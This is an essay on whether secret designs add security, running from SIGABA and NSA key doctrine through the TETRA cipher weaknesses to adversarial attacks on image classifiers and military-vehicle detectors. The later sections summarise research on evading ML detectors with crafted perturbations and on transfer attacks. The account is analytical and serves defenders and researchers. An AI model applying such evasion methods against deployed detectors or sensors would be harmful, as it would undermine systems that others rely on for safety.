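SIGABA moved between one and four of its cipher rotors at each letter, which allowed 30 different movements. Over ten letters, that gives 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, conceivable sequences. Enigma's right-hand rotor moved at every letter and its middle rotor usually moved no more than once in ten, so it had only 11 sequences, ignoring the rare movements of the left-hand rotor. Laurance Safford, a Navy cryptographer, listed the irregular stepping among SIGABA's main strengths. He held that it ruled out every known method of analysis and prevented "short-cut" solutions by an enemy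 who had captured the rotors.

Mucklow calculates that an enemy who knew all of SIGABA's wiring would still face about 2 × 10³² settings. He also gives a much smaller figure, 2⁴⁸·⁴, or about 370 trillion, for the number of ways to order and orient the ten large rotors and set the positions of the five small ones. Enigma's large number of settings had given it little protection because codebreakers could attack parts of the key separately. SIGABA's designers had tried to prevent this, and even the smaller figure was far more than codebreakers could search in 1945.

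The Germans made no progress against SIGABA. In March 1944 one of their signals intelligence units began to study American messages from "a machine of unknown type", almost certainly SIGABA, but it gave up in September. Friedman reports that no enemy ever got hold of a SIGABA, so its security after capture was never tested during the war.

### Guards, thermite and a diverted river

The services had designed SIGABA to stay secure even if an enemy captured a machine, but they still guarded it closely. Armed guards watched the machines overseas around the clock. The Americans did not let the British see one, and at British bases they kept the machines in areas that British personnel could not enter. The Army fitted machines in exposed places with thermite charges, which burn hot enough to melt steel. In a Navy test, thermite melted the critical parts in 97 seconds. The Navy refused to carry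 the charges at sea because it considered a fire aboard a greater danger than the loss of a machine.

The services had one serious scare, when somebody stole a truck and trailer containing a SIGABA. Friedman recalls that this happened outside the headquarters of the 28th Division during the Battle of the Bulge. In his account, the Army searched widely, diverted a river, and found the trailer on the old riverbed with everything still inside. The careless soldiers faced a court-martial. Other accounts, including David Kahn's *The Codebreakers*, place the theft at Colmar, in Alsace, in early February 1945, after the battle. In those accounts, the thief was apparently a French driver who needed a truck and dumped the safes that came with it.

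Friedman says the Army feared that the Germans would copy SIGABA and use it for their own messages, not that the machine had lost its usefulness. The Allies were reading Enigma messages at the time, and they might have been unable to read German messages enciphered with SIGABA. This concern outlasted the war. In 1946 the Army refused to relax the round-the-clock guard on the machines, and the services later withdrew SIGABAs from places where an enemy might seize them and sent a simpler machine, SIGROD, instead. SIGROD resembled machines that the British already had, so losing one would reveal less.

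Friedman's explanation is probably incomplete. According to Mucklow, the services suspected in the last months of the war that an enemy had obtained a SIGABA. He doesn't name the incident, but the timing fits Colmar. General Eisenhower ordered a new set of 15 rotors for each of the 10,060 machines in service. New rotors would not have stopped the Germans from copying the design, so the order makes sense only if he wanted to protect American messages and was unwilling to depend on the daily settings alone.

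The order called for 150,900 rotors. The Navy had more than 200 women wiring them, at an average of 14 a day each. At that rate, 200 women would have needed about 54 working days, though the Army's own workers could have shortened this. Replacing a month's settings, by contrast, required only one sheet of paper per machine. The services also kept reserve sets of rotors so they would not have to wait for new ones if they had to abandon a set.

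### What NSA assumed about captured equipment

The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, took over responsibility for American ciphers. David Boak, who had worked on them for about 20 years, lectured to its employees in 1966. The revised text of his lectures, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), calls a machine's replaceable secrets its "variables". Security was to rest on these and not on the machine, as Kerckhoffs had required.

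Boak gave a practical reason to prepare for losses. NSA designed each machine to serve for 15 to 20 years. In that time, enemies would overrun military units, aircraft would crash in hostile territory, and people would defect. The agency couldn't afford to replace 10,000 or 25,000 machines each time one went missing.

Computer security specialists repeat a blunter version of this assumption. Steven Bellovin, an American computer scientist, wrote in 2009 that, according to a former official of NSA's computer security centre, the standard assumption there was that serial number one of any new device went to the Kremlin. The remark is second-hand and the official is unnamed, so Boak is a better witness to the policy. He says, more mildly, that NSA could not guarantee that a machine would never be lost.

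NSA went further than Kerckhoffs by also requiring its machines to stay secure when an enemy had both the plain text and the ciphertext of some messages. Older machines could be vulnerable in that situation, so clerks had to paraphrase messages or take other precautions. By the time of the lectures, Boak believed that NSA could give a hostile codebreaker large amounts of matching text from most of its modern machines without exposing the key or any other message. With those machines, the capture of a signal log like the one from Schiff 26 should therefore have done much less damage.

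Boak says that customers who learned all this asked a natural question. If the enemy could have the machine without harm, why did they have to pay for vaults and guards? The declassified text omits part of his reply, but he gives several reasons:

- Machines give off faint radio and acoustic signals that may reveal the message. An enemy with a machine in his laboratory can find out exactly where to listen for them.
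- Machines break down. A faulty one might send thousands or millions of badly enciphered characters before anybody noticed, and an enemy who understood the design would be more likely to recognise and exploit them. The same is true of operators' mistakes.
- Users lose keys. In the fiscal year 1972, NSA recorded 325 cases in which somebody lost key material or an unauthorised person saw it, almost one a day. A stolen key is generally of little use to an enemy who doesn't know how the machine works.
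- Codebreakers generally cannot start on a system until they have discovered how it enciphers.

Boak considered the last reason the most important, citing NSA's own heavy spending to find out how foreign systems worked. NSA therefore treated the design of its machines as a second secret, which it hoped to keep but planned not to depend on.

### The routine that makes a loss bearable

NSA limited the damage from losing a key in two ways, which Boak calls supersession and compartmentation. Supersession means replacing keys and codes at regular intervals. NSA replaced most of them every 24 hours, a few every six hours, and others after three days or more. Compartmentation means giving different keys to groups that don't need to communicate with each other. An artillery unit in the Pacific might use the same vocabulary as one in Europe, but with different code groups, so a loss in one region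 would not affect the other.

Suppose that 1,000 stations each send ten messages a day. If they all use one key for a 30-day month, a thief who copies it can read 300,000 messages. If they instead form 50 networks of 20 stations, each with its own key that changes daily, a thief who copies one day's key for one network can read 200. If he copies that network's keys for the whole month, he can read 6,000. Keeping future keys in the safe is convenient, but it partly defeats the purpose of changing them daily.

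Not every network could be small. Some networks that used the KL-7, a rotor machine that NSA introduced in 1955, had more than 2,000 holders. The Navy's KW-37 sent broadcasts to hundreds of ships, all of which needed the same daily key. NSA could add further replaceable parts that changed more slowly:

| Machine | Changed each day | Changed less often |
|---|---|---|
| SIGABA | Order, direction and positions of the rotors | Set of rotors, with another in reserve |
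| KL-7 | How the operator assembled and arranged the rotors | Wiring of the rotors, every one to three years |
| KW-26 (teleprinter) | Punched card | |
| KW-37 (fleet broadcast) | Punched card | Wired plate in the card reader |

Two ships with the same punched card could communicate through the KW-37 only if they also had the same edition of the wired plate. Armed forces change wired plates and rotors less often than the daily key but more often than the machine's design. An enemy who captures one has an advantage until the owner replaces it, but the owner does not have to build a new machine.

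All of this depends on learning about losses quickly. NSA therefore maintained a worldwide reporting system and large reserves of unused material. After a report of a possible loss, it could order an emergency supersession, in which users switched to new keys early. In 1965 an aircraft crashed while carrying about a ton of cryptographic material. Boak says the incident cost money and caused confusion but had a negligible effect on security, because NSA replaced the material before anybody had used it. A similar system might have helped the German navy, but only after it had accepted that a loss was serious.

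Destroying secret material gives the report of its loss time to arrive. Boak recommended paper codes partly because a soldier could burn one with a match. Electronic machines later made destruction easier by holding keys in a memory that the operator could erase in seconds with a switch. The American services call this zeroising. It doesn't erase paper copies in the safe or messages already printed, so crews still have to practise destroying those in the right order.

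An enemy can also use a captured radio to do harm without breaking any codes. Boak quotes a captured Viet Cong document that describes using an American-made set to mislead opponents and direct artillery onto the opponents' own troops. Stations guarded against this with challenges, in which one operator read out some letters and the other used a secret table to find the reply. The table in general use, Triton, allowed 12 correct answers out of 676, so an impostor had about one chance in 56 of guessing correctly. Many holders weren't using Triton because it was slow. NSA planned to replace it in 1974 with an easier table that an impostor could beat one time in 26. Kerckhoffs had demanded that a cipher be easy to use, and Boak likewise explained the change by saying that troops will do without a precaution they find too complicated.

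This also explains why NSA did not try to protect every message equally. Boak told his audience that NSA aimed to make an attack require more effort from the enemy than the message was worth. An artillery observer's code might need to stay secure for only a few minutes, while the most secret messages had to stay secure for many years.

### The *Pueblo* and John Walker

On 23 January 1968 North Korean forces seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, off the port of Wonsan. They killed one of her crew and held the other 82 for 11 months. The crew had tried to burn the secret papers and smash the equipment, but they lacked the time and tools to destroy everything. The North Koreans took large quantities of documents and several cipher machines, including the KL-47 (a naval version of the KL-7), the receiving half of the KW-37, and the KW-7, a newer teleprinter machine that all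 three services were adopting.

NSA's doctrine covered this kind of loss. The Americans knew the ship was gone and what it had carried, so they replaced the keys and kept using the machines. In his revised lectures, issued five years later, Boak still treated all three machines as serviceable and predicted that the services would end up with 38,000 KW-7s.

But the Soviet Union was already getting the keys from John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who worked with secret communications in Norfolk, Virginia. Around the end of 1967, he had walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell them. For years he photographed key lists and put them back. After leaving the Navy he relied on others, chiefly his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, claimed that the material had let the Soviets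 decipher more than a million messages, though that figure does not come from a published count.

The Soviets probably learned about the captured machines from North Korea. Some writers suspect that the Soviets encouraged the seizure so they could use Walker's keys, but this is conjecture. They may not have needed the ship, because Walker and Whitworth also had access to manuals, and the KGB gave Walker a small device for tracing the wiring of the KL-47's rotors. Either way, the machines and keys were more useful to the Soviets together than separately. The machines taken from the *Pueblo* should have revealed very little of what the Navy was sending without current keys, and Walker's key lists would have been much harder to use if the Soviets hadn't known how the machines worked, as Boak's argument for classification implied.

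Short key periods forced Walker to keep stealing. Each key list expired at the end of its month, so he had to risk meetings and dead drops for years to keep the Soviets supplied. Because he delivered the film at intervals, much of it must have reached Moscow too late for current messages and been used to read recorded ones. Separate networks gave less protection than they should have, since his job gave him access to the keys of several.

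Emergency replacement did not help against Walker, because he copied the keys and left the originals in the safe, so nobody reported a loss. The Italians had done the same with the Black Code in Rome. Boak had recognised the danger of undiscovered theft. He said that only covert penetration of the places where NSA produced or stored its keys could come close to a catastrophe, and he thought the controls there made this enormously difficult. Walker did not need to enter those places, because he worked for an organisation that NSA supplied with keys.

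### Did captures create the rule?

Kerckhoffs published his requirements decades before the United States fielded a rotor machine, and Mucklow presents SIGABA as a direct application of them. Friedman made the same argument in 1934 letters to the Patent Office, writing that the keying mechanism should not be a fixed part of the machine, though the passages Mucklow quotes do not mention Kerckhoffs. No American machine had been captured when Friedman wrote, but he had seen how regular rotor movement failed when he broke Hebern's machine.

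Kerckhoffs based his 1883 rule partly on earlier losses, such as the theft of Marshal Suchet's cipher. Later captures confirmed the rule.

Actual losses may have influenced these preparations more than Kerckhoffs's principles did. Kerckhoffs asked for a key that users could change at will, but his six requirements do not include reserve rotors, separate networks, thermite charges or reports to headquarters. Boak justified many of these precautions by listing the ways armies lose things.

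## Does a secret design add any protection?

NSA classified the designs of machines that it expected to lose. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a cipher must not need a secret design to stay secure, but doesn't say that hiding the design is useless. The phrase "security by obscurity" blurs these two claims. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that people sometimes use the phrase only for making concealment the main protection instead of one measure among many. They accept that an engineer who builds in every good protection and also hides the design may make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to find out how the system works. They object to relying on secrecy and to its effects on a system over the years.

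The European police radio standard TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a good test of both claims. A team extracted several of its secret ciphers from a single type of radio, and one of the ciphers was much weaker than its users believed.

### TETRA's secret ciphers

Police forces, armed forces, railways and electricity companies in more than 100 countries use the radio standard TETRA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted the standard in 1995 and published most of it, but not the encryption algorithms. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) dates the algorithms to 1996 and 1997, and reports ETSI's view that obscurity is also a form of security. Manufacturers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them and protect their radios against reverse engineering.

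There were four ciphers, each with an advertised 80-bit key. TEA1 was for general use, TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. Hardly anyone adopted TEA4.

The secrecy lasted about 26 years. In January 2021 three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue began work on the algorithms, and *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) explains how they extracted them from an ordinary Motorola radio. The radio's software, which anyone could download from amateur radio forums, contained an encrypted copy of the cipher that the radio decrypted inside a protected area of its chip. A programming error let the researchers run their own code on the chip. They still couldn't read the protected area, but they could measure how long its decryptions took. When they removed part of a lookup table from the chip's fast memory, any decryption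 that needed the missing part took slightly longer. By timing thousands of decryptions, they worked out the key to the software. They then recovered TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 from software for the same series of radios. They contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and published the algorithms in August 2023.

TEA1 turned out to contain a step that cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the researchers could find the right key in less than a minute on a standard laptop. If a laptop takes a minute to try every 32-bit key, it would need more than 500 million years to try every 80-bit key. Changing the key each day would only have delayed an eavesdropper by another minute. Some people suggested that 32 bits had been enough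 in the 1990s, so Midnight Blue demonstrated the attack on a laptop from 1998.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that nobody could have exported TEA1 with a full-strength key. Manufacturers knew about the reduced key strength, but their customers generally did not. ETSI denied that the reduction was a backdoor and said it had specified its security standards with national security agencies. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2023) replied in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* that this is exactly what a backdoor is.

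Secrecy probably kept some eavesdroppers out of TEA1 for many years, since a criminal gang could not easily have repeated Midnight Blue's work. It would have given much less protection against governments. Some had helped design the ciphers, and Meijer and colleagues think hostile states probably had the specification too. Murgatroyd said ETSI knew of no attacks on TETRA, but someone who only listens leaves no trace on the network.

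Researchers extracted TEA2 from the same type of radio by the same method. According to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*, ETSI pointed out that the research had found no weakness in TEA2 or TEA3. Losing the secrecy of the design therefore ruined TEA1 but apparently did little harm to TEA2, though outsiders have had only a few years to study TEA2.

Secrecy may also have delayed the discovery of a flaw in the part of the standard that was already public. TETRA radios use the network's time to generate the stream of bits that enciphers a message, and they accept that time without checking who sent it. An attacker with a false base station can set the time back and make a radio repeat the stream, much as a German operator's repetition exposed Lorenz. The attack works against every TETRA cipher. Meijer and colleagues say that researchers could have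 found one of the most severe flaws without the secret algorithms, and speculate that the closed design discouraged them from looking. Very few people had published work on TETRA's security before 2023, which supports the idea but doesn't prove it.

### What publication added

ETSI had prepared three replacement ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, when Zetter interviewed Murgatroyd in 2023. He said these were also secret because governments had strongly recommended it. When Zetter asked why ETSI did not publish them anyway, he said he didn't know. That November, ETSI announced that it would publish all its TETRA algorithms.

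*Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (Alich, Askeland and colleagues, March 2025) could therefore list TEA7 with TEA1 and TEA4 as obviously weakened ciphers. Publication did not make TEA7 stronger, but its users could learn about the weakness while the cipher was new, whereas TEA1's users had waited a quarter of a century.

The Midnight Blue researchers found another shortened key in August 2025, in the end-to-end encryption that some users add on top of TETRA. At least one version reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Both Midnight Blue and Murgatroyd had recommended end-to-end encryption to users who needed more protection than TEA1 could give. The design of this encryption had also been confidential, so those users could not easily have checked whether it had the same fault as TEA1.

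Disclosure also created a risk, because attackers could read the published algorithm while vulnerable radios were still in use. Manufacturers could patch some of the flaws, but no patch could lengthen TEA1's key, and a railway cannot replace all its radios quickly. Midnight Blue kept the details private for more than a year and a half and never released working attack code. Even so, CCC (2023), a German hackers' association, advertised a talk that December in which the researchers would describe the "vast amount" of work that remained.

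### When does disclosure help the attacker?

Peter Swire, an American law professor, proposed a way to weigh these effects in 2004. Disclosing a security measure may help attackers, and it may help defenders, including outsiders who find faults and users who need to protect themselves. Because the two effects can vary separately, he distinguished four situations:

| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
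|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open-source software | Warnings that banks or police forces exchange |
| Helps defenders little | Facts that are already public | Military plans and defences |

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on how long the measure would have stayed hidden without it. A pit covered with leaves in front of a fort illustrates Swire's conditions. It may work very well against the first attackers, but the survivors learn where it is and can tell others. The pit stays useful only if few people attack, if they learn little or don't share what they learn, or if the defender can dig a new one somewhere else before the next attack.

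Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a hidden feature. The feature has a 95 per cent chance of staying secret after one attempt but only about an 8 per cent chance after 50, and one successful attacker can tell everybody else. Software and mass-produced equipment are closer to the case of 50 attempts. The Midnight Blue researchers could time their own radio thousands of times without ETSI noticing, and millions of other radios used the algorithm they found.

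A cipher machine is an awkward case for Swire's scheme. Codebreakers can try as many ideas as they like on intercepted messages, they share their results with colleagues and sometimes allies, and the owner cannot quickly change the wiring. The design is therefore unlikely to stay secret. But an army that published it during a war would help its enemy immediately and could expect little in return.

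### An enemy who still has to find the attack

Shannon assumed an enemy who knows the system and has unlimited computing power. Modern cryptographers usually limit the enemy's computing power, because a code that would take a billion years to break is good enough. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, argues that they have not limited the enemy's ingenuity in the same way. They assume that if a practical attack exists, the enemy will think of it, which makes him an "omnipotent programmer". Real attackers have limited skill and information, and Pavlovic thinks a defender can exploit both limits.

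Pavlovic compares security to a card game. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the players know each other's habits (the cipher's design) and hide only their cards (the key). He thinks real security is more like poker between strangers, who also try to work out how their opponents play and to disguise their own methods. Because the contest lasts many rounds, a player who learns faster than his opponent can gain an advantage even if neither can keep a secret forever.

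Pavlovic's toy model is a contest between two territories with equal forces. A defender who only pushes back wherever the attacker strikes will lose, because the attacker can see where he is weakest. He does better if he gives up a little ground and watches what the attacker does there. In the long run this defender wins if he has enough ground to begin with and the attacker keeps moving into the ground he gives up. Pavlovic acknowledges that a real attacker might not keep doing so.

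He also concedes that programs are usually easy to reverse engineer. A program has to run on the user's machine, so its developer cannot lock it away like a document. Film companies had this problem with encrypted DVDs, since every disc had to carry the key a player needed to show the film.

Pavlovic therefore looks for protection that would survive the loss of the code. An attack may be quick to run but very hard to invent. To measure that difficulty, he defines the logical distance from a system S to an attack A as the running time of the fastest program among the shortest ones that can turn a description of S into a description of A. A designer would want this distance to be large for every attack, but the distance from an attack back to an improved system to be small, so that defenders could repair a fault more easily than attackers could find one.

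For example, he imagines a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P does not equal NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but cannot be found quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it, despite a million-dollar prize for settling the question. A method of breaking the cipher might well exist, and might even run quickly, but the cipher would be safe until somebody found the proof.

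Nobody has built such a system, and a designer would find it hard to know in advance that an attack would be difficult to find. The Polish attack on Enigma fits Pavlovic's description quite well, since looking up the day's key was quick once somebody had thought of cataloguing the cycle lengths, but it took only a few good mathematicians to invent the attack.

Pavlovic's argument applies better to the codebreakers' own secrets. The Germans could have changed their procedures if they had understood the methods that the Allies hid behind cover stories.

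### Who looks for faults in a closed system?

Computer scientists who oppose secret designs usually argue that more people will find the faults in an open one. In October 2026, Park and Park turned this argument into a mathematical model in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. Sunoo Park also worked on the paper by Hall and colleagues.

The model contains two kinds of people who search for faults. Well-meaning searchers report what they find, and hostile ones exploit it or sell it. Each searcher chooses which system to examine. Open systems cost nothing to examine, while closed ones cost k, which represents the work of getting past the secrecy. If several people choose the same system, searcher i finds the fault first with probability

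w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + w(s₂) + ... + w(sₙ))

where s is a searcher's skill and w(s) is the weight that this skill carries. Both kinds of searcher are equally skilled on average, but hostile ones tend to gain more from success. Selling a fault can bring in far more than a company's reward for reporting it.

The simplest version has a hostile searcher, a well-meaning searcher, an open system and a closed system. Suppose examining the closed system costs 2, and finding a fault is worth 10 to the hostile searcher and 3 to the well-meaning one. Suppose also that each searcher's chance of being first is 30 percentage points higher on the closed system, because he would face less competition there. That advantage is worth 3 to the hostile searcher, which is more than the cost, so he examines the closed system. It is worth only 0.9 to the well-meaning searcher, so secrecy deters him and he examines the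 open system instead.

Park and Park prove that, more generally, someone who finds a fault in a closed system is more likely to be hostile than someone who finds one in an open system. This does not yet show that the closed system is less secure, because perhaps nobody will search it. In the model, if the expected number of searchers is m, the chance that nobody searches is e⁻ᵐ.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that an open system attracts five searchers on average and hostile people make up 20 per cent of them, while hostile people make up 60 per cent of those who try the closed system:

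| System | Expected searchers | Chance that a hostile searcher is first |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | 20% |
| Closed, hardly anyone tries | 0.3 | 16% |
| Closed, several people try | 3 | 57% |

When very few people look for faults in a closed system, secrecy helps slightly, even though it has driven away most of the well-meaning searchers. The main theorem excludes this case by assuming a large enough pool of searchers. If hostile searchers are also more common among the people with most to gain, a hostile searcher is more likely to find the fault first in any closed system than in any open one.

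A small pool is sometimes enough. Park and Park calculated how many searchers are needed if a fifth of them are hostile. When hostile searchers valued success twice as much as the others on average, and the other settings were moderate, ten were enough. When motives were almost equal and the other settings stayed the same, 54 were needed. The least favourable combination they tested required 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, so the real thresholds are probably lower.

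The theorem also requires that some well-meaning people can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the proof may fail for very large numbers of searchers, though Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers. The model also ends when someone finds the fault, but a well-meaning searcher's report improves security only if the owner can then fix it.

TETRA fits much of this model. Its secrecy made research expensive, and governments had far more to gain from reading police messages than three consultants did from publishing a paper. The consultants needed a research grant and spent more than two and a half years on the project, including the disclosure process. But the model leaves out that a fault can remain after a well-meaning searcher reports it, as the 32-bit key did for TEA1's users.

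### Would a wartime cipher have enough friends?

A wartime cipher easily meets two of the assumptions. The enemy has much to gain from breaking it, and a secret design makes that harder but not impossible. But there are few well-meaning outsiders to report its flaws, because most people with the skill to break it work for one of the governments at war. A British mathematician who found a fault in Enigma, for example, would not have told the Germans.

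If every outside searcher is hostile, openness loses the advantage the theorem gives it, and publishing the design would only save the enemy money. In the invented example, the chance that a hostile searcher finds the fault rises to 99 per cent for the open system, compared with 26 per cent for the closed system, which hardly anyone tries.

The commercial Enigma partly tested this. British and French codebreakers solved versions of it, but their governments had no reason to tell the Germans, so skilled people examined the open design without its owners getting any useful reports. The German army's secret changes probably helped keep Knox from solving its version until the Poles shared their solution, though the Poles had needed only a few months to find it.

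An army can have its own experts look for weaknesses in a design without publishing it. Friedman gave his assistants a new field machine, and they solved its messages within 35 minutes. The method works only if the experts are good enough and their superiors listen. The German navy gave Frowein the job in 1944, when it was too late, and the US Army adopted the M-209 despite Friedman's warning because it had nothing better.

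In peacetime an army can also draw on outsiders. The American government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs. It approved AES for classified information in 2003. An army that uses a public cipher like AES can still hide how its radios work. The Motorola radio used AES to protect the secret TETRA ciphers, and the Midnight Blue researchers bypassed it by timing the chip, not by finding a fault in AES.

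This is close to what Hall and colleagues mean by secrecy as one measure among many. It is hard to say how much time the extra layer gains. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study, partly because nobody can observe how a closed system would have fared if it had been open. Researchers have, however, experimented with concealing a machine-learning model's defences. Hall and colleagues also warn that secrecy tends to weaken systems indirectly over time, which an owner may not notice until the secret is out. Before then, the owner can at least ask what users would have to do if the design were published. In 2023, TEA2's users had to install the patches for TETRA's other faults but could keep using the cipher. Midnight Blue advised TEA1's users to treat their radio traffic as unencrypted.

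## How much does an enemy gain by knowing a detector's design?

Nobody can find out how TETRA would have fared if ETSI had published its ciphers from the start, but researchers can make that kind of comparison with a machine-learning model. They can attack the same model twice, once with its weights and once without, and compare how many mistakes it makes. In published tests, the difference ranges from very small to very large. It depends on the model, how closely the attacker can imitate it, and whether he can get his pattern in front of the sensor.

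### Why researchers give the attacker everything

Kerckhoffs's principle became the norm in this field after many defences had failed. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few recent defences had withstood attackers who adapted to them, and that other researchers had quickly found most of the published tests to be wrong or incomplete. The inventors had often tested their defences only against existing attacks, which were not designed to get round them.

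White-box attackers usually work from the model's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the error. Some defences made the gradient useless but left the model just as prone to mistakes, a fault called gradient masking. An attacker who knew about the defence could recover the missing information by querying the model or using a different formula. Such a defence works only while the attacker doesn't know about it, and Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to avoid relying on that kind of secrecy. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

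Another of their reasons applies even without an enemy. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Someone who searches for it with full access to the model has a much better chance.

The practice also suits academic research. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box testing as the most common way to evaluate robustness, because it permits the strongest attacks and researchers publish their models openly. The paper adds that an attacker with no limits can usually get past any defence, so testing against one is a sanity check rather than a realistic simulation of an enemy.

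Surviving a white-box test guarantees that a model is safe from less informed attackers only if the test used the best possible attack, which researchers can rarely calculate. They try several good attacks instead, so an untried one may still defeat the model. Failing the test shows that the model has a weakness, but not whether an enemy needs the weights to exploit it or whether anyone could reproduce the altered pixels with paint on a truck.

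### RAND's five attackers

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether adversarial examples could hide a valuable military target from the US Defense Department's sensors. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they measured how much of the damage from such attacks depends on inside knowledge.

Researchers trained a small model to sort tiny colour photographs, 32 pixels square, into ten categories such as cars, dogs and ships. It classified 73 per cent correctly. They then simulated attacks by five enemies who knew different amounts about it. Only one enemy had the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training. The others had to train a surrogate model, devise attacks against it, and rely on those attacks also working on the original.

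| What the enemy knew | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

The enemy who knew neither the training data nor the architecture did 55 points of damage, 85 per cent of the 65 points possible with full knowledge. Stealing the weights added only two points for an enemy who already had the training data and the architecture, because he could train his own model, which would make much the same mistakes.

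Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may differ for other models, and their set-up favoured the enemy who knew neither the data nor the architecture. The photographs were so uniform that he could easily train a similar model, which the researchers suggest as one explanation for his success. He could also alter every pixel of the image directly, which an enemy on the ground cannot do. He guessed the architecture wrongly, but the researchers do not say how far off he was. They give details only for the enemy who had just the training data, whose model had 32 hidden layers where the real one had 64. Even those numbers are doubtful, because a note describes the real model as having three layers.

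The experiment may also understate the value of knowing the weights. The attack that used them cut accuracy to 8 per cent, already below the 10 per cent that blind guessing would score, so they could not have added much more. The researchers used a fast attack that changes the image in one step, but attacks that take many small steps tend to do more damage, especially when the attacker knows the model in detail. If a stronger white-box attack had cut accuracy to zero, 55 of the 73 percentage points lost, or 75 per cent, would have needed no inside knowledge.

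The one-point gap between knowing only the data and knowing only the architecture is too small to show which secret is more valuable. RAND nevertheless advised the Defense Department to prioritize protecting its weights and training data, because an enemy must spend more time and money for every fact it lacks. In a note to the report, RAND conceded that such knowledge gave only a minor advantage in the experiment, and that the owner should weigh this advantage against the drawbacks of secrecy.

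### Does it help to hide a defence?

RAND's model had no protection against adversarial examples. An owner who has protected a model might reasonably want to keep that secret. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether he should. They tried nine attacks using 181 image models, with 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. Some of the models were built to resist adversarial examples, and others were undefended.

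The attacker never had the target's weights. He could prepare his examples on a defended or an undefended surrogate, and on average he did better when his choice matched whether the target was defended. The last three columns of the table below give error rates. The rates under attack are averages over the nine attacks, and the ranges in the final column cover three different defended surrogates.

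| Photographs | Target | Error without attack | With an undefended surrogate | With a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, as in RAND's test | Undefended | 6% | 77% | 21–28% |
| Small | Defended | 12% | 15% | 19–21% |
| Larger | Undefended | 24% | 57% | 30–32% |
| Larger | Defended | 28% | 30% | 32–33% |

The top row agrees with RAND's result that an attacker can badly damage an undefended model without having seen it. Transfer was much weaker against defended models, but earlier tests had understated it because they usually used only undefended surrogates. On the small photographs, the best attack against defended targets added 4.6 points of error with an undefended surrogate and 17.2 with a defended one.

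To find out what secrecy was worth, Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice as a game. For one attack on the larger photographs, the target's error rates were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces that his model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41 per cent. If the owner keeps quiet and uses the undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time, at random, the attacker causes an average error rate of 36.07 per cent with either surrogate. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 points. An owner who announced that his model was undefended would face an error rate of 58.16 per cent, so defending it lowers the rate by almost 22 points even if the attacker knows about the defence.

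Secrecy made a difference in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and photographs, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also pick the most effective attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on the larger photographs and not at all on the small ones. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that openness can conflict with security. Their figures support that, but they support defending the model much more strongly than hiding the defence. The researchers expect secrecy to help more if the owner can choose among several different defences, but they did not test this.

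### Military vehicles and a change of sensor

Neither experiment involved a detector. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) attacked one in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used video of seven Soviet-designed military vehicles, including a T-72 tank, and two civilian ones, all driving in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find the vehicles, then used its weights to calculate one faint pattern that they could lay over any frame of the video. The pattern changed no pixel by more than about 3 per cent of the full brightness range.

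They measured the result by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher the better a detector finds objects, places boxes around them and names them. A pattern calculated from vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced the score at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07 on average. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95 per cent for this test, but the reductions it lists for the seven distances have a median of about 90 per cent. At 4,500 metres the detector scored only 0.10 even without the pattern, so the pattern could not lower the score much there.

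The researchers also trained separate detectors for daytime infrared, night-time infrared and visible light. All three had the same architecture and the same training procedure. For each, they calculated a pattern from two of the vehicles, then tried it on all three detectors. The table gives the average reduction in the score:

| Pattern made for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light |
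|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
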